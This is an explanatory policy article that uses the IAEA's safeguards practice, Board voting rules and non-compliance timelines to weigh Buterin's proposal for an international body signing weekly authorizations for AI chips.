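# The IAEA's safeguards record as evidence for an agency holding AI compute keys

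## The weekly signature proposal and what the IAEA does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the intergovernmental organization that checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Since 2023, politicians, company heads and academics have often named it as a model for governing artificial intelligence (AI). One proposal for slowing dangerous AI development would ask far more of such a body than governments have ever asked of the IAEA. The body would hold a secret cryptographic key, called an authorization key, and decide every week whether to use it to issue the signature that large AI chips would need to keep running. The IAEA has never had the power to turn off anyone's machines, so its record is evidence about a key-holding agency only by analogy. Still, for nearly seventy years it has had to establish facts and reach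 decisions while the governments it inspects sit on its board.

### How a soft pause would work

The proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin's essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly). "d/acc" is his label for speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack and that spread power. People in AI safety had objected that if human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies would be too slow on its own, and governments would also have to slow down the bad ones. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his earlier writing, and the essay responds to it.

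Buterin's first choice is liability rules, under which courts would hold the users, deployers or developers of an AI system responsible for the damage it does. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over on the way to a catastrophe, which would give many people a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. He favors liability partly because it does not depend on technical details that soon go out of date. As an example of such a detail, he cites California's SB-1047 bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a state-of-the-art model for $6 million. He would turn to hardware only if he became convinced that liability rules were too weak.

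In that case he wants the capability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period, to buy time for humanity to prepare. This is the soft pause. The mechanism he sketches has four steps:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted control module into new industrial-scale AI hardware. Consumer devices do not get one.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each decide whether to sign an authorization. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation.
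3. Operators fetch the signatures over the internet and feed them to their chips. If all three are valid, the chips run for another week.
4. If any signature is missing, every chip with a module stops.

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key, including the chip, can check that a signature fits a message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The message could be as short as "run during week 31 of 2030". It needs the date because otherwise an operator could reuse an old signature forever. It contains no serial number, so a signature that works for one chip works for all of them, and there is no practical way to authorize one data center without authorizing the rest. Buterin suggests that the module could also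 require a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, so that a signer could not secretly give one to a favored customer.

"Three of three" means that the chip stores three public keys and requires a valid signature under each. A thief would have to steal all three private keys to forge an authorization, but any one of the signing bodies can stop the chips by withholding its signature. More generally, in a k-of-n scheme, n parties hold keys and any k of them can authorize the chips. With two of three, the chips would keep running if one body refused to sign or was offline. In a threshold signature in the strict sense, the parties hold shares of a single key, and any k of them can jointly produce one signature without anyone assembling the whole key. The chip then has only one signature to check, but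 the balance of power among the signers is the same.

That last property makes accidental halts more likely. A year of normal operation requires all 156 signatures. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a thousand for reasons unrelated to AI risk, such as a technical fault or a deadlocked vote, the chance of getting through a year without an accidental halt would be 0.999 to the power of 156, or about 86 percent. The world's AI data centers would then shut down by mistake roughly one year in seven. If only two of the three signatures were required, the same failure rate would cause an accidental halt about once in 6,400 years, but two bodies could then overrule a third that had seen a real danger. Buterin gives no failure rates, and these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that an agency with a key would have to be extraordinarily punctual, regardless of how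 good its judgment was.

The switch has only two positions, so the signers could not choose how large the cut would be. Whether it reached 90 to 99 percent would depend on how much of the world's computing power was in hardware with a module. Consumer machines would keep running, and so would industrial chips made before the scheme began. A soft pause would therefore have little effect until some years after manufacturers started fitting the modules. The effect would also not last. Buterin calls both liability and the pause button temporary stopgaps, because he expects that a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

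Buterin wants all-or-nothing signatures mainly because of militaries. He thinks they are the most likely to cause an AI disaster, and he expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own forces. A legal order to shut down can include exceptions and tends to gain them over time, but exceptions are hard to grant when a signature works on every device. For the same reason, he rejects the strategy of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win a decisive lead in AI and then more or less force China to accept limits. If people have to be limited, Buterin would rather limit everyone equally.

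Buterin's essay mostly argues against trusting central authorities, yet his pause button depends on three of them. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which in his account failed for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne, and he warns that the center is often itself the source of the risk. Requiring all three bodies to agree protects against one that authorizes too freely, but any one of them could still stop the chips for bad reasons or under pressure.

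Buterin also doesn't name the signers. He asks only for "major international bodies", so the comparison with the IAEA comes from the wider debate on AI governance and from a rough similarity in function. The similarity is closer than it may look, because he expects random inspections to verify the hardware. Inspectors would have to visit data centers and check that operators had not tampered with the modules, and the IAEA routinely inspects industrial sites around the world.

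### The agency and its organs

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in 1953, and the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force in 1957. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the agency's work into three tasks: developing safeguards standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting nuclear research and access to its benefits. Promotion was part of the agency's mandate from the start. Under Article II of the Statute, the agency is to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure that its assistance does not further any military purpose, but only "so far as it is able". The drafters evidently did not expect the agency to be able to stop a determined state.

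The first safeguards rules, Belfield notes, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The IAEA's job grew with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under the NPT, five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges it to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five have no such obligation and have opened only the civilian facilities they chose to offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA safeguards only particular items and sites there. So the IAEA most thoroughly inspects the states that have given up nuclear weapons. Buterin's demand for equal footing would rule out a similar arrangement for chips.

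The agency has three main organs. The General Conference of all member states (178 when Belfield wrote) meets for about a week each year and approves the budget. Its seventieth session opened in Vienna on September 14, 2026, with an address by the Director General, Rafael Grossi, which Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) describes as optimistic despite world tensions. The Board of Governors has 35 member states, meets several times a year and makes the main political decisions, usually without a vote. The Director General leads the Secretariat, which is the agency's staff and includes the inspectors.

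In a key-holding agency on this pattern, the Secretariat would presumably guard the key, since diplomats do not run secure hardware. Authority to sign is a separate matter, and Buterin's sketch does not specify whether the staff could sign on their own authority or would need a decision from the governments on the Board every week.

### One cycle of safeguards

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for checking that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of the work is keeping records of the material, which inspectors compare with what is physically there. In nearly all NPT states, the legal basis is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the state declares all its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies the declaration.

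The state first sets up a national accounting system, sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, and describes the design of each nuclear facility. Inspectors visit to confirm the report and the designs. The agency and the state divide the facilities into zones called material balance areas, where they can measure all the material that enters and leaves. From then on the state reports changes. If a plant receives or ships material in March, for example, the report is due by the end of April.

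About once a year the operator of a plant takes a physical inventory, which means measuring everything on site, and inspectors come to verify it. They compare the plant's own records with the reports the state has sent to Vienna. They count containers and weigh some of them, and they take radiation readings to confirm that the contents match the labels. They may also take small samples for laboratory analysis. Then they close the balance:

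MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the material received, Y is the material shipped, and PE is the inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plutonium store began the year with 400 kg, received 60 kg and shipped 50 kg. According to its books, it should now hold 410 kg. If the measured inventory is 409.2 kg, the MUF is 0.8 kg. A nonzero MUF is normal, because scales have errors and powder sticks to the insides of pipes. Analysts in Vienna have to judge whether the gap is larger than such causes can explain.

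The IAEA judges amounts of nuclear material against the significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount for which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive device. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent enrichment. The figures allow for processing losses, which is one reason the plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

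The gap in the imaginary store is a tenth of a significant quantity and would probably worry nobody. Large plants are much harder to check. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An uncertainty of 1 percent in closing the balance, about what the IAEA expects for plants of this type, would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone cannot show whether a significant quantity is missing at such a site, so the IAEA also uses continuous monitoring instruments and has inspectors present more often.

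Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. An operator can cut an IAEA seal with ordinary tools, but the seal will show that somebody did. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors have no power to shut a plant down or remove the material. All their tools are for detecting violations, in the hope that a state that expects to be caught will not attempt them.

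How quickly the IAEA aims to detect diverted material depends on how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon. The traditional goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The shortest goal is about four times as long as the weekly interval at which Buterin's bodies would have to sign.

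After each round of inspections, the IAEA tells the state what it found. The Secretariat then evaluates everything it knows about the state over the calendar year and reports its conclusion to the Board, normally for the following June meeting, so a finding that covers January can reach the Board about seventeen months later. For most states with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If a state also has an Additional Protocol in force, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, the agency may conclude that *all* nuclear material did. For most states in most years, the process ends there. If the figures or the state's explanations do not add up, the Director General reports this to the Board, which can make a non-compliance finding and refer the case to the UN Security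 Council.

### Who has asked for an "IAEA for AI"

The phrase caught on in mid-2023. Belfield lists academics, companies, states, the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres among those who took it up, but concedes that nobody had a substantive design at the time. His own design is the fullest of those described here. An International AI Agency would set standards for the most capable AI systems, monitor compliance and spread the benefits, matching the IAEA's three tasks. Its auditors would at first monitor remotely, using cryptography, and might later visit data centers. He contrasts this with a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, modeled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping.

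In February 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and stressed that it should be able to act rapidly, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In September he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared before the Security Council to ask for safeguards. Amodei asked for common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). At home, the two companies have preferred a different model. OpenAI said that month that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulator of US brokers, as AFP reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

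Guterres has become more specific. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, he asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He named nuclear energy as one of the technologies that had earned public trust because their makers were held accountable.

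All of these people asked for an inspector, a standard-setter or a forum. None of them proposed that an international body hold a key to other people's chips, so their support for an IAEA-style agency should not be counted as support for Buterin's scheme. Even this milder idea has powerful opponents. At the September meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", ABC News reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology.

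Belfield's proposal comes closest to letting an agency switch chips off. He would back his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT, under which a state without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced AI chips. The agency's findings would carry weight because a country could lose its supply after a bad one. But exporting governments, not the agency, would withhold the chips, and this would affect only future deliveries, so chips already in the country's data centers would keep running.

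## How signing for chips differs from inspecting uranium

When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it informs other governments, which decide how to respond. A key-holding agency would act on its own, by not signing. This changes what happens when a decision is late and whom a decision affects, so the IAEA's record needs some adjustment before it can serve as evidence about such an agency.

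### Reporting and switching off

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who find a violation must report it to the Director General, who must pass it on to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state is in non-compliance, it must inform all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that this process is automatic in theory, because the word "shall" makes each step binding. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat list the penalties that the agency itself can impose as suspending, ending or withdrawing nuclear assistance. These are mild, and a state that can manage without the assistance has little to fear from them.

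Heavier penalties have to come from governments, so enforcement depends largely on what the great powers want, as the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024). One of his examples is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure to the IAEA. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's membership privileges after finding that it had broken the chemical weapons treaty. Stricter measures had to go through the Security Council, where Syria's supporter Russia has a veto, and the attempt to pass them failed.

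A veto of this kind would be useless against a key. If one signer's refusal is enough to stop the chips, no friendly government can overrule that refusal afterwards. Governments would have to pressure the signer beforehand or remove the control modules from their own chips.

States might well succeed in removing the control modules, because a module has to keep working in the hands of an owner who wants to defeat it, whereas an IAEA seal only has to show that somebody cut it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed hardware controls and does not expect perfect protection from any of them. A government with a specialized laboratory could alter the circuits of an individual chip, though doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Ansari would settle for the IAEA's own standard, under which tampering has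 to leave traces that inspectors can find. But an agency that found such traces could no longer control those chips with its signatures. Like the IAEA, it could only report the state and wait for others to act. A key would therefore give the agency direct power only over states that leave the modules in place.

### When nobody decides

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026). It voted to refer the case to the Security Council almost 65 weeks later, on September 9, 2026 (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The previous referral took less time, following a September 2005 finding in February 2006 (MyJoyOnline). The Board may have had good diplomatic reasons for waiting, and no reactor or centrifuge in the world had to stop because of the delay.

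Under a weekly signature, 64 signing dates would have passed in the longer of those two gaps. If each signature had needed a decision that the Board could not reach, every chip with a module would have been idle for over a year, including chips belonging to people accused of nothing. This reverses the IAEA's default, under which an accused state carries on as before when the agency fails to decide.

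An agency could partly undo the reversal through its own rules of procedure. Its board could instruct the staff to sign every week unless the board votes to stop. The chips would still halt without a signature, but a deadlocked board would no longer cause a halt. However, those who want a pause would have to assemble a majority for it, as the states that wanted to refer Iran had to. If that took them 65 weeks, the pause might well begin too late, since Buterin wants to gain only one to two years at a critical period.

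The two kinds of agency also set their deadlines differently. The IAEA bases its deadlines on how fast a state could make a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency's planners assume the worst case, in which the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has tested the process, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. The weekly interval in *d/acc* is not based on how fast an AI danger would grow. Buterin favors it because going online every week would be annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. An agency might reasonably choose a longer interval, which would give it more time for each decision but make a pause take longer to begin.

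### One signature for every chip

By 2022 the IAEA had dealt with six cases of non-compliance, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022), and each concerned a single state. An agency that signs for chips could not target a single offender by withholding a device-independent signature. If inspectors found that a data center operator in one country had disabled the modules in 10,000 chips, withholding the signature would stop every compliant operator's chips while those 10,000 kept running. Withholding it therefore makes sense only as a response to a danger from AI development as a whole. For individual offenders, the agency would need another sanction, such as the export restrictions that Belfield proposes.

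A switch that stops some chips and not others is technically conceivable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes licenses allowing each chip a limited number of calculations before its operator has to request more. The authority could normally approve requests automatically, but refuse them if the chip had been moved to a prohibited country or was linked to a banned organization. This is closer to the IAEA's practice of judging parties one at a time, but it also brings back the exemptions and favors that Buterin wanted to rule out.

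Selectivity also accounts for much of the political difficulty. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because it gives whoever controls it leverage that many states would find unacceptable. The IAEA, by contrast, works with its members' consent and cannot disable nuclear facilities remotely. An all-or-nothing signature removes the most obvious form of this leverage, since nobody could use it to threaten one country alone. But a country with many data centers would still suffer far more from a pause than a country with few, and might suspect a signer of refusing for that reason.

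Refusing to sign would do enormous harm in any case, because a halt would interrupt medical research and ordinary commerce along with whatever had alarmed the signers. A responsible signer would therefore hesitate even on fairly strong evidence, and an irresponsible one could win large concessions by threatening to refuse. The module's design could reduce the harm somewhat. Ansari describes a scheme in which chips drop to 1 percent of their performance when their license expires. That would match the largest cut Buterin wants and might keep a few essential services running.

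### Two of three, or all three

In *d/acc*, Buterin expects that the mere ability to pause would do developers little harm until a critical moment came. This holds only if the signers almost never miss a week by accident. Under the earlier illustrative assumption that each signer independently fails in one week out of 1,000, a three-of-three rule gives about a 14 percent chance of an unintended stop each year. Under two of three, a stop requires at least two failures in the same week. With p = 0.001, the probability of that is

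3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

per week, or about 0.016 percent per year. The two-of-three rule is roughly 900 times safer against accidents.

Much of this advantage depends on the signers failing independently. Suppose that once in 10,000 weeks a common cause, such as a war or a fault in software that all the signers use, prevents at least two of them from signing. This alone would produce an unintended stop in about 0.5 percent of years, more than thirty times the earlier figure. The risk under the three-of-three rule would hardly change, because most of it already comes from single failures. A two-of-three rule would therefore benefit considerably from having signers that are in different places, use different equipment and answer to different political authorities.

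The signers also have to stop the chips when there is a real danger, even if a government has captured one of the signers. If the chips need k of n signatures, k signers acting together can keep them running and n − k + 1 can stop them. For the table, suppose each honest signer has a 60 percent chance of recognizing a real danger and refusing to sign in time, again independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Signers who can keep chips running | Signers who can stop them | Unintended stop, per year | Stop in a real danger | Stop in a real danger if one captured signer always signs |
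|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 3 | almost 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.016% | 65% | 36% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | 14% | 94% | 84% |

Under the three-of-three rule, a captured signer that always signs cannot keep the chips running by itself, because either of the others can still stop them. But a captured signer that refuses to sign can force a pause alone and keep it going for as long as it likes, or offer to end it in return for something. Under a two-of-three rule, a single captured signer can neither force a pause nor prevent one that both of the others want. If it never signs, though, the other two must both sign every week, and the chance of an unintended stop rises to about 10 percent a year.

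The choice of rule also affects Buterin's demand that at least one of the bodies have no military affiliation. That body could stop the chips on its own if all three had to sign, but under a two-of-three rule the other two could keep the chips running over its objections.

A grace period would also reduce accidents. If each signature were good for two weeks instead of one, a signer would have to miss two weeks in a row to stop the chips. On the same assumptions, the yearly risk under three of three would fall to about 0.016 percent, and every signer would keep its veto. But a deliberate pause would begin a week later, and the calculation understates the risk of political failures, because a board that is deadlocked this week will probably be deadlocked next week too. Nobody has tried any of this in practice. Ansari finds no prototype in which several parties jointly control AI training by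 cryptographic means, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, argue for learning from the IAEA. They call its verification system a "vital role model" and point to its layers of evidence, which include material accounts, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. They say the system has repeatedly caught violators, including North Korea in the 1990s and Iran in the early 2000s. They admit that enforcement has been weaker, and that North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Their pause button would copy the IAEA's verification but build enforcement into the hardware, with licenses that an authority can revoke, so they do not treat the IAEA as a precedent for holding a key.

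Critics mostly attack the comparison between nuclear technology and AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that nuclear weapons need special materials, which inspectors can detect even in the faintest traces, while AI is essentially software and may be impossible to contain. But they called the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s.

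The usual argument for treating chips like uranium is that they are physical objects, even if software is not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and several of them propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium. Some supporters of this idea acknowledge that chips give off no radiation and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel. Electricity use can reveal a large data center, but Ansari notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. An all-or-nothing signature avoids part of this difficulty, because inspectors enforcing a pause need to know whether the modules are intact, not what the chips were calculating. The signers would still need to know a great deal about AI systems to decide when a pause was justified.

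*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even chip controls may let too much through. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips to China despite export controls. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the chip supply chain, but Chinese companies may eventually catch up.

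Smuggling is a weaker objection to a signature than to export controls, because a smuggled chip with an intact module would need the signature wherever it was. Rival manufacturers are a stronger objection, since a factory outside the scheme could leave the module out. The module might also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that a related control, a meter built into the chip, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough hardware. If a signature module took as long, it would become effective in five and a half to eight years, while the critics who persuaded Buterin to consider a pause feared superintelligence in about six.

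Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This difference partly helps a soft pause. The IAEA has to worry about 8 kg of plutonium, but a pause that aims to cut computing power by 90 percent can tolerate a leak of several percent. Who holds the remaining computing power matters more. If 5 percent of the world's computing power kept running and most of it belonged to one government, the pause would give that government a commanding lead.

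Their remaining point, that AI is a general-purpose technology, is the hardest to answer. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University (2026), contrasts the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a substance. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and military nuclear use was never so clear either. She points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where peaceful use ended, and that states settled the line by negotiation. This makes the judgment look less unusual, but it does not reduce the harm of stopping everyone's chips at once.

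Governments may also disagree about whether the danger is real. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had left no doubt about nuclear weapons. Röhrlich finds this account too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and governments took more than a decade after the war to set up an international agency. She adds that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Disagreement about AI therefore does not rule out an agency, but governments might well accept a weaker one than Buterin has in mind.

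Wasil's objection that enforcement fails when a great power objects is about institutions, and it carries over to AI most directly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, found a related weakness, which is that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. They suggest that unusual patterns in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. They would give this work to a new organization, with no role for the IAEA. Automatic triggers seem sensible for inspections, where a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary visit. But if a false alarm blocked a signature, the result would be a worldwide halt, so somebody would still have to take responsibility for refusing to sign.

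Hatz reports that most works on an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, and that many reject copying any single institution. But she defends the comparison because it can supply concepts, help people avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires chips to resemble uranium. Her review also covers the Baruch Plan, a closer precedent for a key-holding agency than the IAEA. Under the plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has much weaker powers.

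Governments would have more reason to fight over an agency that held compute keys than they have ever had to fight over the IAEA, because their data centers would depend on it. A key-holding agency would therefore probably do worse than the IAEA where the IAEA has been slow or has bent to pressure, and the IAEA's successes are weaker evidence that such an agency would succeed. Funding and staffing may be exceptions, since governments might pay more for an agency that could stop their chips.

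### Seven things a key-holding agency must do

The differences above suggest seven requirements, and the IAEA's history bears on each of them.

1. **Decide on time.** The agency has to produce a signature or a deliberate refusal 52 times a year. If its board cannot meet that pace, it needs a standing rule for ordinary weeks.
2. **Release by rule.** Operators must know the conditions for a signature in advance, and no member should be able to add new ones in the week it is due.
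3. **Know the facts.** Inspectors have to find hidden data centers and disabled modules, and the agency has to recognize a danger serious enough to justify stopping every chip.
4. **Hold to the facts under pressure.** Its findings must stay the same when a powerful government wants different ones.
5. **Cope with defiance.** Some state may expel the inspectors or strip out the modules, and the agency needs a response that does not punish everyone else.
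6. **Stay funded.** A large contributor must not be able to stop the signatures, or buy them, by withholding its money.
7. **Be technically competent.** The staff must protect a key that governments would try to steal, and detect tampering in hardware that its makers understand better than they do.

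## How the Board of Governors decides

The decisions of the IAEA's Board of Governors are its closest equivalent to a weekly decision on signing. Each of the Board's 35 member governments has one vote. The Board normally holds five regular meetings a year, in March, June and November, and before and after the General Conference in September. It can meet much faster in an emergency, but its findings against states have taken from a couple of months to more than six years.

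### How a state gets a seat

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, states can join the Board by two routes. In the first, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials such as natural uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced state in any area that has none of the ten. In practice, the Board designates 13 members.

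The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and Southeast Asia and the Far East one each. The remaining two are open to countries from several regions. An elected member must leave the Board after one term, but the Board can designate the same advanced states year after year.

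Nobody has settled how to measure "most advanced". *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations over the Board's composition, describes two attempts. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of distributing seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and budget contributions, and concluded that it was futile to rely on any single factor. In the 1990s a group of experts largely agreed on the criteria but could not agree on their weights.

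The Board has no measure of which states are "most advanced", so it has mostly followed habit. In 1957 the "most advanced" seats went to Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. All ten, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, were on the Board for 2025–26 (IAEA, 2025). By 1969 the US delegation already spoke of "11 de facto permanent members".

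Politics sometimes overrides the technical criterion. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt, although South Africa, then under apartheid, had the more advanced nuclear industry. But Russia has kept its seat despite invading Ukraine. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) calls it "unacceptable" that a designated member keeps violating another member's sovereignty, but acknowledges that the Board based its designations that week on the Statute.

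A powerful newcomer can get a seat on the Board quickly. When China joined in 1984, Mayhew writes, the Board agreed to an extra designated seat without discussion, and China took it that year, six years before the amendment creating it entered into force. Developing countries had been asking for more elected seats since 1977, but the General Conference did not approve an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 until 1999, and two-thirds of the member states must accept it before it takes effect. By 2025 only 68 had done so, and the agency had grown so much that 120 were needed. Since 2017, acceptances had risen by about one a year and the number required by slightly more, so at this rate the amendment will never enter into force.

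Some members cannot stand for election to the Board, because a candidate has to belong to an area group and the groups may turn applicants away. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried to join one for more than 30 years before the Far East group admitted it in 2025. Twelve members still have no group. A recent plan to find groups for 17 states, including Israel, made no progress.

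### Counting the votes

Most Board decisions need only a simple majority. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint the Director General, change or suspend the rules, or reopen a question that the Board has decided within the past four months. The Board can add other subjects to this list by a simple majority, but it has not added non-compliance findings or referrals. A tie defeats a proposal, and a quorum is 24 governors.

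Both thresholds apply to governors "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain. On June 10, 2026, the Board voted on a resolution demanding that Iran account for its enriched uranium and let inspectors into its nuclear sites. According to the Associated Press reporter Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access*, 21 states voted in favor and ten abstained. Russia, China and Niger voted against. One state did not vote because it was in arrears on its contributions. The calculation is

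votes cast = 21 + 3 = 24, so a majority = 13

The resolution therefore had eight votes more than it needed. It would also have passed under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 16 votes. Even if all ten abstaining states had voted against it, it would have passed by 21 to 13. Because only three states opposed it, four votes in favor would have been enough, as long as enough other states were present for a quorum.

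Abstentions mattered more in June 2011, when the Board found Syria in non-compliance over a suspected secret reactor and referred it to the Security Council. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent, so fewer than half of the Board's 35 members were enough to refer Syria. If all 11 abstainers had voted no, the resolution would have failed in a 17–17 tie. Abstaining lets a government avoid offending either side, but it usually helps the sponsors, who need only more yes votes than no votes.

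The Board meets in private unless it decides otherwise, so the public usually learns the vote count from diplomats who speak anonymously. A state that wants to know how its representative voted on its citizens' chips might reasonably expect more than anonymous accounts, and an agency holding a key to AI compute would probably have to publish its votes.

### From first evidence to a finding

The Statute sets no deadline for either a finding or a referral. The table gives the delays in the seven cases, with the evidence that prompted each case. "None" means the Board made the finding and ordered the referral together.

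| State | Finding | Votes (for–against–abstaining) | First evidence | Time to finding | Further time to referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 18, 1991 | count uncertain | inspections after the Gulf War, from May 1991 | about two months | none |
| Romania | June 1992 | no vote | disclosure by its new government, spring 1992 | a few months at most | none |
| North Korea | April 1, 1993 | 28–2–4 | samples from the first inspections, mid-1992 | about nine months | none |
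| Libya | March 10, 2004 | no vote | its own announcement, December 19, 2003 | 12 weeks | none |
| Iran | September 24, 2005 | 22–1–12 | disclosures by an opposition group, August 2002 | 37 months | 19 weeks |
| Syria | June 9, 2011 | 17–6–11 | US intelligence, April 2008 | 38 months | none |
| Iran | June 12, 2025 | 19–3–11 | uranium traces, early 2019 | more than six years | almost 65 weeks |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment. Syria's delay would be seven months longer if counted from Israel's bombing of the site in September 2007. The Board took only weeks to make its second finding against North Korea, in February 2003, after the country had expelled the inspectors.

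In three of the four quick cases, the facts were hardly in dispute. Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors were there under a Security Council resolution. Romania's new government reported what its communist predecessor had done. Libya had announced that it was giving up its weapons program. The Board praised its cooperation and referred the case for information only. North Korea contested the evidence, but it refused a special inspection and then announced that it was leaving the NPT, so the Board had little reason to wait.

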